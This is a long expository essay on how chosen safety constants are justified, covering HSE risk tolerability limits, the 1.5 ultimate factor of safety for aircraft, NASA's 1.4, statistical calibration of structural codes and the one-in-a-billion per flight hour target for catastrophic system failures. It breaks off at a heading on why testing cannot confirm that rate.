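# Justifying safety thresholds that are chosen rather than measured

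## What a chosen safety constant is and what it is asked to do

Engineers and regulators use numbers to decide whether a machine, a plant or a piece of software is safe enough, and many of those numbers are chosen rather than measured. For example, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of death as roughly the highest that any large group of workers should bear for much of their working lives. An assessor, who checks safety arguments made by others, would ask why the figure is 1 in 1,000 and not 1 in 500 or 1 in 2,000.

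The 1 in 1,000 limit comes from HSE's work on nuclear power. In February 1988 HSE issued the first version of a document on the tolerability of nuclear risks, following a recommendation by Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, applied the limit to work in general. For members of the public on whom others impose a risk, the limit is ten times stricter, at 1 in 10,000. HSE justified the limits on the grounds that it had derived them for the activities that are hardest to control and that they reflected international agreements. Neither ground is a reason to choose 1 in 1,000 over a nearby figure. HSE acknowledged this, describing such boundaries as the outcome of deliberation and negotiation, which reflects the "value preferences of stakeholders" and what is practicable. In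 June 2025 HSE stated that it had no intention of changing the framework's principles.

A chosen safety constant is a number in a safety argument that someone fixed by judgement, convention or agreement rather than estimated from data. Such numbers are hard to avoid because a designer must decide how thick to make a beam, and a regulator whether to license a reactor, before anyone has measured everything relevant to the decision.

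### Four kinds of constant

Suppose a town puts a pedestrian crossing with traffic lights on a road 12 metres wide. The council decides that no more than one pedestrian in a thousand may still be in the road when the traffic moves off. That is a *target*, a constant that sets how much risk is acceptable. The engineer assumes that practically everyone walks at 1.2 metres a second or faster and so needs at most 10 seconds to cross. The walking speed is an *assumed parameter*, a constant that stands for a fact about the world and can therefore be false. The engineer then gives pedestrians 12 seconds. The extra 2 seconds are a *margin*, a constant that sets how far a design must exceed the worst load or condition its designer expects. The controller stops the traffic once someone has waited 40 seconds at the kerb, because the council fears that people who wait longer will cross on red. The 40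 seconds are a *trigger*, a constant that starts an action when a measured quantity crosses it. The current at which a household fuse breaks the circuit is also a trigger.

British safety regulation contains all four. The 1 in 1,000 limit is a target. In 2001 HSE described how its experts set a workplace limit by taking the highest exposure to a substance at which studies had found no harm and reducing it by an uncertainty factor, which is a margin. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) explains that the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which oversees British nuclear sites, normally judges the risk to the public by considering a hypothetical person, who may live on the site boundary. The location of that person's home is an assumed parameter.

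HSE's advice on new housing near chemical plants is an example of using risk levels as triggers. Under the 2001 criteria, HSE advised against most developments where a hypothetical resident's yearly risk of death exceeded 10 in a million, raised no safety objection below 1 in a million, and looked more closely at anything in between. HSE also regards risks below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable, so the same value can be a target in one place and a trigger in another. An assessor has to establish how the argument uses a number before asking whether the number is well founded.

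### Why a target and an assumption need different grounds

No survey can prove the council's target wrong. If a researcher found that one pedestrian in 400 was still in the road when the traffic moved, the crossing would miss the target, and the council would have to decide whether to rebuild the crossing or accept the risk.

Accident statistics also bear only indirectly on HSE's limit. In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of death at work was 1 in 12,984 in agriculture and 1 in 21,438 in construction, against 1 in 388,565 in services. *Workplace deaths near historic lows in Great Britain* (CIR Magazine, July 2026) gives 8.09 deaths per 100,000 workers in agriculture, forestry and fishing, or about 1 in 12,400, and 0.37 per 100,000 across all industries, or about 1 in 270,000. All these averages would still be well below the limit if a regulator halved or doubled it. Averages can also hide the few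 people in the most dangerous jobs, whom the limit is meant to protect. HSE said in 2001 that its limits "rarely bite". The figures show that British industry can do much better than 1 in 1,000, but not how much risk a worker ought to bear for a wage.

HSE distinguished three criteria that regulators use to judge risks. Under an equity criterion, everyone has a right to a certain level of protection, whatever the benefits of the activity, which often leads to a fixed upper limit on individual risk. A utility criterion compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, and a technology criterion requires state-of-the-art controls in all circumstances. HSE reported objections to using any of them alone. Under an equity criterion, regulators can be forced to make decisions about unrealistic worst cases. A utility criterion sets no upper limit on risk, and a technology criterion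 would require furniture workshops to be as clean as medicine factories. HSE's own framework combines the three. Regulators use data to apply each criterion, but the choice among them is moral and political.

A regulator can also base a threshold on a risk that society has already tolerated. HSE regards an accident that kills 50 people or more at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The criterion comes from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warned that it might not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Public tolerance also does not match the number of deaths. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, puts typical yearly deaths in the United States at over 400,000 from medical errors and 35,000 on the roads,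 against none from airplane crashes or nuclear accidents. He attributes public alarm largely to dread of mass harm to people who did not choose the exposure and cannot control events.

Targets can still be criticised, since a company can misapply one in ways that anybody can check. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018) list common mistakes, drawing on their work as risk consultants. One mistake is to reason that if a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year is tolerable for one person, the tolerable risk for ten people is 1 in a million. A limit on individual risk stays the same however many people share the danger. The size of the group matters for societal risk, which needs its own limit.

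Measurement can prove an assumed parameter wrong, even if the council has voted for it. If the council assumes that people walk at 1.2 metres a second, someone with a stopwatch can find that many residents of a nearby care home walk at 0.8. They need 15 seconds to cross and have 12, so the traffic starts while they are still 2.4 metres short of the kerb.

A false assumption is not always dangerous. For example, a risk calculation may assume that someone lives on the boundary of a nuclear site. If the real neighbours live further away and are less exposed, the calculation overstates their risk. Engineers call such an assumption *conservative* because it makes the system look less safe than it may be. An assessor therefore wants to know both how likely an assumed value is to be wrong and in which direction it is likely to be wrong.

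Setting a margin or a trigger requires both factual estimates and value judgments. Whether 2 extra seconds are enough depends on how wrong the engineer's estimate of walking speed could be, and on how much traffic delay the town will accept for extra caution. The right waiting time depends on when pedestrians lose patience, and on how the council weighs their safety against delay to drivers.

### Assurance cases and conditional guarantees

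Safety engineers bring such numbers together in an *assurance case*, also called a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, gives it three elements: a claim, evidence about the system, and an argument that the evidence is sufficient to establish the claim. At the crossing, the claim is that pedestrians who set off as their light turns green will reach the other side before the traffic moves. The evidence includes the measured width of the road and a test of the timer. The argument is that crossing 12 metres at 1.2 metres a second takes 10 seconds, which is less than the 12 seconds allowed.

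The walking speed is a stated assumption in the safety case. *Safety Justification Frameworks*, a paper by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues on the control systems of nuclear plants, allows assumptions to serve as evidence alongside established facts. This is convenient, but a hurried reader may mistake an assumption for a fact. The paper's safeguard is a cycle of review and challenge, in which people look for evidence that could overturn a claim.

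What the division at the crossing provides is a *conditional guarantee*, a proof or calculation that a system is safe provided its assumptions hold. Rushby shows where such a guarantee stops. He splits the assurance of a system into four claims:

1. What the requirements ask for is what the customer wants.
2. The world really is as the assumptions have it.
3. A system built to the specification would meet the requirements, as long as the assumptions hold.
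4. The finished system does what the specification lays down, again as long as the assumptions hold.

For software, engineers can often support the third and fourth claims with formal proof, some of it automated. Such proof cannot support the second claim, because only evidence about pedestrians can make the figure of 1.2 metres a second more credible. Civil aviation's record suggests that a similar gap between a correct program and a safe system matters in practice. Rushby reported in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious airplane incident to faulty software, but had traced some to faulty requirements for systems implemented in software.

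### What a record without failures can demonstrate

*Demonstrated safety* starts from observation. Someone runs the system or watches it in service, counts the failures, and infers a bound on the rate of harm at a stated confidence level. In the simplest case, no failures occur.

Suppose that failures arrive at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of getting through T hours without one is then e^(−λT). A high rate makes a clean record unlikely, so a clean record is evidence against a high rate. To reach confidence C, the analyst rules out every rate at which a clean record would have had a probability below 1 − C. The highest rate that remains solves the equation e^(−λT) = 1 − C, and this gives the *failure-free bound*:

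λ ≤ −ln(1 − C) / T

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so after 3,000 hours without failure the bound is 3/3,000, or about 1 failure in 1,000 hours. The true rate may be far lower, but if it were as high as 1 in 1,000, only one such test in twenty would pass without a failure. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and the bound after the same 3,000 hours rises to about 1 failure in 650 hours. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, use the same two multipliers for software that runs continuously.

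The confidence level is also a chosen constant, and Ladkin and Littlewood decline to endorse 95% or 99% for general use. STAT T&E COE (2013), a centre that advises on US military testing, examines a "three times rule" that programmes use for 80% confidence. The tester runs the system for three times the required mean time between failures (300 hours for a 100-hour requirement) and accepts at most one failure. A system that only just met the requirement would pass with probability e^(−3) × (1 + 3), or about 20%, so the confidence level is about 80%.

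The failure-free bound holds only if the system stays unchanged, the test represents future use, and somebody notices every failure. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, point out that an engineer who alters the software must restart the count unless there is a good reason why the earlier hours still apply. For the test to be representative, Ladkin and Littlewood require the distribution of inputs to be identical, not just similar. Their example is a program with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. If that combination is absent from the operating record but occurs occasionally in a new application, the program will stop doing its job each time, despite its clean record. Undetected failures affect the calculation more directly, because the analyst enters zero failures when there were some. Even a careful log may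 miss failures, since one fault can mask another.

Daniels and Tudor doubt that most software can meet the conditions. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If an operator had started it on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020. At 95% confidence, the formula would then have supported a rate below about one failure in 11,700 hours, and the program would have failed the next day. The example is consistent with the mathematics, because four years without a leap day do not represent use that includes one, but an assessor who had only the log could not have discovered the problem. Ladkin and Littlewood defend the method but want separate documentation that each condition holds. They consider the method better suited to systems that return to the same starting state after every use, as some nuclear protection systems do.

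Demonstrated safety therefore also rests on assumptions, though these concern how closely the test resembles later use. At the crossing, an observer could watch 3,000 pedestrians without measuring their walking speeds. If all of them crossed in time, the council could claim with 95% confidence that its target of one in a thousand was met, provided the sample included the care home's residents and icy mornings in the usual proportions. Smaller targets require more observations. Demonstrating a limit of one failure in a billion hours would take about three billion hours without failure, and ONR notes that there is usually little historical experience of rare and severe accidents to draw on.

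## The 1.5 factor of safety in aircraft structures

An airliner's wing must be able to carry 1.5 times the heaviest load its designers expect it to meet. Structural engineers call this multiplier the ultimate factor of safety.

Larsen and Raju's *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach* defines the *limit load* as the maximum load expected on the structure in its lifetime and in the entire fleet. Multiplying the limit load by 1.5 gives the *ultimate load*. Suppose an airliner weighs 200 tonnes and its limit load is a pull-up at 2.5 g, which makes everything on board weigh two and a half times as much as usual. The wings then have to lift about 500 tonnes. Under American rules, they must carry those 500 tonnes without harmful permanent bending, and 750 tonnes for at least three seconds without breaking, though the higher load may leave them unusable.

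Regulators also choose much of the limit load, so a factor of safety is hard to judge in isolation. Ebner (1957), in *The Problem of Structural Safety with Particular Reference to Safety Requirements*, compared American and German rules for very heavy aircraft. The German rules applied a factor of 1.8 to a limit load of about 2.0 times the aircraft's weight, so the wing had to carry 3.6 times the weight. The American rules applied a factor of only 1.5, but to a limit load of 2.5 times the weight, so the wing had to carry 3.75 times the weight, about 4% more than under the German rules.

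### Where the number came from

In 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote to his father that he was building his machine to sustain about five times his weight and was testing every piece (quoted in Muller and Schmid, *Factor of Safety*, 1978). During the 1920s designers used a single ultimate load for each type of aircraft, without separating the expected load from the margin. Many believed that this left a factor of about 2, but flight tests gave reason to doubt it. In 1924 James Doolittle, an Army pilot, pulled up sharply at 162.5 miles an hour in a Fokker fighter and recorded 7.8 g. The design figure was 8.5 g, so the factor in that manoeuvre was about 1.09.

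After these tests the Americans raised the ultimate requirement for fighters to 12 g. Ebner notes that this was roughly 1.5 times the 8 g that pilots had reached. Nobody seems to have applied this ratio as a rule, so it is probably not the origin of the modern factor. Muller and Schmid report that a Navy fighter later reached about 10 g, which leaves a factor of only 1.2 against a 12 g requirement, and that no further increase followed.

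The US Army Air Corps formally adopted the 1.5 factor in 1930, according to Zipay, Modlin and Larsen in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*. It first applied the factor to tail loads, then made it a general design requirement in March 1934. A single factor allowed it to standardise strength criteria that had differed between aircraft types. Engineers had also noticed that aircraft with an inferred factor of 1.5 were flying safely. This suggested that 1.5 was adequate, but could not show that 1.4 would have been too low or 1.6 wasteful. Modlin and Zipay state in their 2014 slides, *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft*, that nobody could substantiate the number statistically at the time. Muller and Schmid describe it as a compromise opinion based on flight operations.

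Another account traces the 1.5 to the properties of aluminium. A metal part *yields*, or bends permanently, at a lower stress than the stress that breaks it. If the breaking stress is 1.5 times the yield stress, a part that just survives the ultimate load will also just avoid yielding at the limit load, so one calculation covers both requirements. In *White Paper on Factors of Safety*, a NASA audit, Raju, Stadler and colleagues (2012) give this as the reason engineers accepted a factor they call arbitrary. They say 17ST, the common structural alloy of 1932, had a ratio of 1.5.

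Zipay and colleagues reject the story that the factor came from the ratio of ultimate to yield strength in aluminium alloy. They reprint material data from 1940 in which plain 17ST sheet has a ratio of 1.72. The alloy with a ratio close to 1.5 was 24ST, at 1.55, and the Air Corps had already adopted the factor for tails when it began to use that alloy. They are wrong to add that no other airframe material of the period had such a ratio, since their own table gives 1.53 for a steel widely used in the 1920s and 1.52 for spruce in bending. Muller and Schmid also conclude that the ratio supported the decision without influencing it. Their conclusion rests almost entirely on histories by people close to the events, among them A. Epstein of the Air Corps and F. R. Shanley of the Civil Aeronautics Administration, and these are better evidence than a similarity between two numbers.

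Other countries were slower to settle on 1.5. Hans Reissner had proposed a factor of 3 in Germany in 1912, and German rules moved between 1.8 and 2.0 from 1926 to 1936. Britain required 2.0 until 1936. In 1944, Montagnon was still urging British authorities, in *The case for factors of safety of 1.5 instead of 2.0*, to use 1.5 throughout their strength requirements and, at the same time, to revise the assumed flight conditions to agree better with records from actual flights. Ebner thought the fluctuations reflected the uncertainty inherent in the values.

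### Why spacecraft use 1.4

NASA's factor for metal spacecraft structures is 1.4. Zipay and colleagues trace it to a US Air Force study for the X-20 Dyna-Soar, a planned spaceplane. The engineers lowered the ultimate factor from 1.5 to 1.4 to make the booster lighter. Because they were unsure how large pressurised tanks would behave under flight loads and heat, they paired it with a factor of 1.1 against yielding. They intended the 1.4 for that booster only, and never without the 1.1. NASA's programmes later accepted 1.4 with a yield factor of 1.0, which gives no extra protection against yielding.

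NASA made a factor of 1.4 a common standard in 1996, based on the consensus judgement of a working group of structural engineers from all its centres. Engineers from crewed and robotic programmes agreed on the same minimum because a lower one would have saved little weight for the added risk. In a study of aluminium aircraft built between 1930 and 1950, structural weight varied roughly with the factor raised to the power 0.604, which suggests that reducing the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 saves about 4% of structural weight, and reducing it to 1.25 saves about 10%.

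Zipay and colleagues argue that NASA made up for the lower factor by making loads above the limit less likely. For instance, NASA updates a rocket's steering software on launch day to suit the winds and restricts how a vehicle may fly during re-entry. NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2014) also requires well-defined limit loads and controlled manufacturing before its factors can be used.

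Some engineers then used the argument about well-known loads a second time. For the space shuttle's external fuel tank, NASA allowed a factor of 1.25 on steady, highly predictable loads, such as weight and constant thrust, and kept 1.4 for the rest. A part with 75% predictable load needed a combined factor of 0.75 × 1.25 + 0.25 × 1.4, or about 1.29. Below 75%, the full 1.4 applied. Raju and colleagues accepted the change for the tank because flight experience, tests and manufacturing data supported it. But they objected to the approach in general, arguing that well-known loads had already justified the step from 1.5 to 1.4 and could not justify another.

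A factor of 2.0 for untested structures spread in much the same way as the 1.4. Early in the shuttle programme, engineers agreed to accept it for modifications to Air Force payloads that had already passed strength tests. Designers of other payloads picked it up, and some began to treat it as permission to skip testing. Zipay and colleagues call this unacceptable, and NASA now warns in its standard that a larger factor does not by itself justify omitting a test.

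### What the factor covers

Engineers disagree about what the extra 50% is for. Zipay and colleagues list three purposes:

- unintended loads above the limit load
- bending beyond the limit that could endanger the structure
- parts that are thinner than the analysis assumed but still within manufacturing tolerance

They exclude errors of analysis, poor design, variation in material strength and manufacturing mistakes from what the factor is meant to cover. They regard it as luck if the factor saves an aircraft with a misdrilled hole.

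Raju and colleagues give almost the opposite account. They say the factor covers limitations of the analysis, fabrication defects and variations in material properties, but not uncertainty about external loads or major variation in materials. Ebner included loads, stresses, materials and dimensions.

The disagreement matters because a designer can count the same margin twice. A wing built to carry exactly 1.5 times its limit load would survive a gust that took the load to 1.4 times the limit. It would also survive a bad batch of metal that cut its strength by 10%, to 1.35 times the limit load, as long as the load stayed at the limit. But the same gust would break the weakened wing. One engineer may have relied on the margin to cover gusts and another to cover weak metal, without either making an arithmetical mistake.

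Aircraft do sometimes exceed their limit loads. In 1966 a Boeing 707 broke up near Mount Fuji in turbulence, under a gust load that investigators estimated was considerably above the design limit. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747SP fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, and the people on board experienced up to 5 g. The crew recovered and the aircraft held together. Because 5 g is twice the 2.5 g in the example above, the factor of 1.5 cannot fully explain why the aircraft survived. An aircraft that has burned fuel is also lighter, and most parts are stronger than the minimum values that designers use. These cases show that aircraft sometimes need the margin, but they cannot show whether 1.5 is the right size.

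### Equal factors and unequal safety

Suppose that the load on a part varies around a mean of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the part's mean strength is 1.5. If both follow the normal distribution and are independent, the probability that the load exceeds the strength is

P = Φ(−(1.5 − 1.0) / √(0.1² + s²))

where s is the standard deviation of the strength and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If strength varies by 10%, s is 0.15. The gap between the means is then 2.8 combined standard deviations, and the part fails about 3 times in 1,000. If strength varies by 5%, s is 0.075, the gap is 4 standard deviations, and the part fails about 3 times in 100,000. Both parts have a ratio of 1.5 between mean strength and mean load, yet one is nearly ninety times as likely to fail.

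Aircraft designers allow for some of this by using statistical minimum values for material strength instead of averages, and by applying the 1.5 to a limit load near the top of the load range. The margin of safety therefore depends heavily on how the limit load is defined. Zipay and colleagues offer a simple model in which every airframe breaks exactly at the ultimate load, loads follow a normal curve centred on zero, and the limit load is a chosen number of standard deviations from the centre. With the limit load at three standard deviations, a factor of 1.5 puts failure at 4.5, which about 3 in a million load events exceed. Lowering the factor to 1.4 raises this to about 13 in a million. Keeping the factor at 1.5 but setting the limit load at two standard deviations raises it to about 1,350 in a million. Real storms need not follow a normal curve, and Zipay and colleagues warn against relying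 on the model alone, but the comparison suggests that an assessor should spend at least as much time on the limit load as on the factor.

### The Airbus A380 wing and the shuttle's O-rings

In February 2006 Airbus bent the wings of an A380 test airframe upwards in Toulouse to show that they could carry the ultimate load. The wings broke at about 1.45 times the limit load. The *margin of safety*, which is the strength left over once a design has met its factor, was therefore 1.45/1.5 − 1, or about −3%. Airbus added roughly 30 kg of reinforcement to the wing design and showed, with calculations checked against the test, that the strengthened wing would reach 1.5. European and American regulators certified the aircraft in December 2006.

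There is a good reason to hold a manufacturer to 1.5, even though nobody had shown that 1.45 was dangerous and NASA requires less than that of a crewed spacecraft. If regulators accepted 1.45 after a failed test, the next manufacturer could ask for 1.42, and regulators would find no obvious place to stop in the history of the factor. Limiting the load can also be an alternative to reinforcing the structure. When NASA found in 1999 that the tail of the shuttle Columbia had a negative margin, it changed the ascent path to keep the load down. It lifted the restriction after later flight data gave a better estimate of the load.

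Airbus's 1.45 was the ratio of a measured breaking load to a defined limit load, but before the loss of the shuttle Challenger in January 1986, NASA officials used the term "safety factor" for something quite different. On some flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. After one flight, the erosion reached a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when it was cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials concluded that they had a safety factor of three.

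The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, objected to this in an appendix to its report. He described a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under the load it was meant to bear. The bridge has not collapsed, but he wrote that it has "no safety factor at all", because the designers did not intend the beam to crack. The designers of the booster had not intended the O-rings to erode either. Feynman added that nobody understood why erosion was deeper on some flights than on others, so there was no basis for assuming that it would stop at a third. The officials had divided the damage that would destroy the seal by the damage they had seen so far. A factor of safety requires a limit load at which the part still works as designed, and the O-rings had already failed to meet that requirement.

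### Calibrating factors statistically

Civil engineers have largely replaced the single factor with *load and resistance factor design*. The designer multiplies each kind of load by its own factor, usually above one, and multiplies the calculated strength by a factor of one or less. The designer then checks that the adjusted strength exceeds the sum of the adjusted loads. One American rule for buildings uses a factor of 1.2 for the structure's own weight and 1.6 for the people and furniture on its floors, whose weight is harder to predict. For steel in tension, the strength factor is 0.90 against yielding and 0.75 against rupture.

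The people who write such codes obtain the factors by calibration. Larsen and Raju describe five steps:

1. Define the class of structures and the ways in which they can fail.
2. Set an objective, such as a target reliability.
3. Establish how often each safety check arises in practice, so that the most important ones count for most.
4. Choose a measure of how closely a draft code meets the objective.
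5. Try codes of increasing complexity and adopt the simplest that comes close enough.

The work took seven years for American steel buildings. A common yardstick is the reliability index β, which compares mean strength R with mean load Q:

β = ln(R/Q) / √(V_R² + V_Q²)

V_R and V_Q are the standard deviations of strength and load, each divided by its mean. A higher β means a lower probability of failure. For steel, the calibrators chose a β of 3.0 for members such as beams and 4.5 for the connectors that join them. For a load that varies by 10%, solving the formula for R/Q gives the ratio of mean strength to mean load that each target requires.

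| Target β | Strength varies by 5% | Strength varies by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.40 | 1.53 |
| 4.5 | 1.65 | 1.89 |

Calibration gives the less predictable part a larger ratio, which removes the arbitrariness in the earlier example. But somebody still has to choose the target reliability, whether 3.0 or 4.5. The calibrators chose it by assessing the reliability of existing designs, which they assumed to be safe and economical, so the new factors still depend on the judgement behind the old ones. A target reliability can at least be debated openly, as regulators debate failure-rate targets for aircraft systems. American building standards vary the target with the consequences of failure, from a yearly failure probability of about 1 in 8,000 where a collapse would threaten few lives to 1 in 10 million for essential facilities. Larsen and Raju want aerospace engineers to adopt the method,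 but point out that NASA had not set the target reliability against structural failure that calibration requires.

### Where probabilities are not known

The targets also apply to what Larsen and Raju call "error free structures". The philosophers Neelke Doorn and Sven Ove Hansson explain why that qualification matters in *Should Probabilistic Design Replace Safety Factors?* (2011). They list five things that engineers use safety factors to guard against: higher loads than expected, worse materials than expected, imperfect theories of how a part fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Engineers can often estimate probabilities for the first two from data, but usually not for the other three. A calculation that leaves those three out will make a structure look safer than it is. Extra strength may help against all five, including those nobody has quantified. Developers of AI models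 who add safety margins to their capability thresholds have a similar reason.

Doorn and Hansson want engineers to use both safety factors and probabilistic methods, which they consider useful for setting priorities and comparing safety measures. A designer who relies only on a general safety factor cannot tell which parts are most likely to fail, and may add weight where it does little good. Raju and colleagues make the same criticism of the traditional method.

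Doorn and Hansson's list is in some tension with Zipay and colleagues, who insist that the 1.5 factor does not cover errors of analysis or manufacture. They are compatible if the list describes what extra strength can do and Zipay and colleagues describe what an engineer may count on. A wing with 50% extra strength may well survive a calculation error, but a designer who knows of the error must still correct it, because the margin may already be needed for a gust. NASA's standard keeps fixed factors as the rule, on the grounds that experience has shown them to be adequate, and allows probabilistic criteria only with case-by-case approval.

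## One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

Regulators require a safety margin in an airliner's structure, but they judge its systems, such as the hydraulics, electrical supply and flight-control computers, by probability. They call a system failure *catastrophic* if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The average probability of such a failure must be on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour or less. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives the history of this target in an appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its advice to manufacturers on how to show that their systems are safe enough.

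### From one in a million to one in a billion

In the 1960s British regulators had to decide what to require of Concorde, the supersonic airliner. The reasoning that they began there, and completed when they extended the Concorde rules to other aircraft, has four steps:

1. A severe accident happens about once in a million flight hours.
2. About 10% of severe accidents result from the design of aircraft systems, so the rate from that cause should be below 1 in 10 million hours.
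3. An aircraft has no more than 100 possible system failures that would be catastrophic.
4. If each of the 100 receives an equal share of the allowance, each may occur at most once in a billion hours.

In one line:

10⁻⁶ × 10% ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The accident rate was observed to within an order of magnitude, and the 10% was a rough estimate. The second step uses the word "should", which makes it a requirement rather than a record of past accidents. Somebody had to decide that it was acceptable for a new airliner to be about as dangerous as the existing ones, much as British ministers decided that the risk at Canvey Island was just tolerable.

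The count of 100 possible catastrophic failures was an assumption. The original Concorde standard limited the combined probability of all catastrophic failures to 1 in 10 million and gave no figure for any one of them. Regulators then found that adding up every hazard was onerous and somewhat impractical. If each of the 100 assumed failures gets an equal share of the combined limit, an engineer can check one without knowing anything about the others.

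If an aircraft has 1,000 such failures instead of 100, and each just meets the limit, their combined probability is 1 in a million per hour. That is ten times the allowance for systems and equals the rate from all causes that the derivation started with. To stay within the allowance, each failure would need a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. In practice, many failures will be much less likely than the limit, so the sum overstates the danger, but nobody can tell by how much without the addition that the regulators wanted to avoid. The FAA also accepts a calculated probability of up to three times the limit as being "on the order of" 10⁻⁹. A hundred failures at that level would total three times the allowance.

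The threshold depends just as much on the other inputs. Repeating the derivation for a fleet with one severe accident in 10 million hours would give 10⁻¹⁰.

The FAA also defines the requirement in words, saying that a catastrophic failure condition should not be expected to occur in the entire life of all aircraft of one type. If a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft and each flies 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 60 million hours. A failure condition with a probability of exactly one in a billion per hour would then occur 0.06 times on average, which roughly fits the definition. But 100 such conditions would together cause six failures on average, so the fleet could lose six aircraft even though each analysis met its target. If the manufacturer sells 10,000 aircraft, a single such condition has a 45% chance of occurring at least once, which is too likely to fit the FAA's definition.

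### How engineers use the figure

Engineers first list the ways each function of the aircraft could fail and how serious each failure would be. The allowed probability falls as the severity rises. It is about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for a *major* failure, which significantly reduces safety margins, and 10⁻⁷ for a *hazardous* one, which may kill or seriously injure a few people.

For the most serious failures, engineers often draw a *fault tree*, which starts with the event they fear and works down to the component failures that could cause it. They multiply the components' failure probabilities where several must all fail, and add them where any one failure would be enough.

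Suppose that pilots lose control if two flight-control computers both fail during a one-hour flight, and that each computer fails once in 30,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the probability of losing both is (1/30,000)², or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, which is acceptable. Now suppose both computers draw power from one supply, which fails once in 10 million hours. This adds 10⁻⁷ to the probability, bringing the total to about a hundred times the limit.

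A more reliable power supply would not make this design acceptable, because FAA rules forbid any single failure, however improbable, from causing a catastrophe. Engineers must treat multiple failures as a single failure unless they can show that the failures are independent. The FAA makes a narrow exception for failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would dismiss as impossible, but engineers may not use a probability to claim it. The ban is sensible because it limits how much depends on any one failure rate, and the FAA concedes that data on component failures are usually too imprecise for accurate estimates.

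Multiplying failure probabilities also requires the failures to be independent. On 24 June 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash near Java and lost all four engines. The crew restarted engines and landed safely in Jakarta. If each engine failed once in 100,000 hours, independently of the others, the chance of losing all four in the same hour would be 10⁻²⁰. But these failures were not independent, because all four engines had taken in the same ash. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) opens with this flight and argues that regulators' reasoning about redundancy leads to imperfect predictions of what backups achieve. The FAA tells manufacturers to search for shared causes of failure, such as leaking fluids, fires and maintenance errors, but they can search only for causes that somebody thinks of.

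Hidden failures need separate treatment. A backup valve may jam without anyone noticing, and the aircraft may then fly for months with only one more failure between it and a catastrophe. For such faults the FAA accepts a criterion of 1/1000: the failure rate multiplied by the longest time the fault could stay hidden must not exceed one in a thousand. If the valve jams once in 100,000 hours, mechanics have to check it every 100 hours. The failure that would complete the catastrophe can then have a probability of up to 10⁻⁶ per hour, since

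1/1000 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹

The 1/1000 is another chosen constant. A 1 in 100 chance of a jammed valve combined with a second failure at 10⁻⁷ also gives 10⁻⁹, but that aircraft would spend up to 1% of its flying time one failure away from disaster. The criterion limits this exposure, which the billion-hour figure alone would allow. If frequent checks would require mechanics to do complicated work on the flight line, where they might make mistakes, the FAA allows a longer interval between checks than the criterion would, provided the manufacturer keeps it as short as it can.

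### What the service record supports

The FAA states that the probabilities apply only to hazards that engineers can control statistically, and that they are not accident-rate goals or expectations. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The FAA has nevertheless kept the values derived for Concorde, on the grounds that fail-safe design, with its mixture of calculation and judgement, has continued to produce acceptable safety in service.

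This is a good reason to keep the whole regime, but it is little evidence for the number itself. The aircraft in the record also had to satisfy the ban on single failures. Mechanics inspected them, trained pilots flew them, and regulators ordered repairs after incidents. No comparable fleet has flown under the same rules with a limit of 10⁻⁸, so no one can tell how much the stricter limit of 10⁻⁹ contributed. The Air Corps had the same difficulty when it saw that aircraft with a strength factor of 1.5 were flying safely.

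Even a very long record might not reveal the difference between this target and one ten times looser. Suppose the failures in an aircraft's fault trees add up to 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, and causes nobody modelled, such as design mistakes and shared faults, add another 5 × 10⁻⁸. A fleet of these aircraft would then suffer an average of about 0.55 catastrophic system failures in 10 million hours. If regulators relaxed the target tenfold and designers used the whole allowance, the average would rise to 1. Zero or one failure in that time would be compatible with either target.

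An accident can be evidence against a particular calculation, but the inference needs care. If engineers calculated a failure's probability as 10⁻⁹ per flight hour and it happened within the first 10 million hours, either the calculation was wrong or an event with a 1% chance occurred. But if the aircraft had 100 possible failures, each with that probability, the chance of at least one in the same period would be 63%. An assessor who picks out the failure only after the accident could easily conclude that a correct calculation was wrong.

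The FAA's recent rule-making also suggests that regulators don't change the number when something goes wrong. In *System Safety Assessments*, a rule issued in August 2024, the FAA acknowledged that accidents and incidents had occurred partly because its standards did too little to control hidden failures. Under its existing rules, whose criteria dated from 1970, it could certify an aircraft with a hidden fault that could combine with one more failure to cause a catastrophe. The new rule limits those combinations but keeps the billion-hour figure.

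In some cases the FAA does not use probabilities at all. Passengers may need emergency lighting and escape routes in so many different circumstances that the agency could not define scenarios for calculating a failure rate. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

### Why testing cannot confirm the rate

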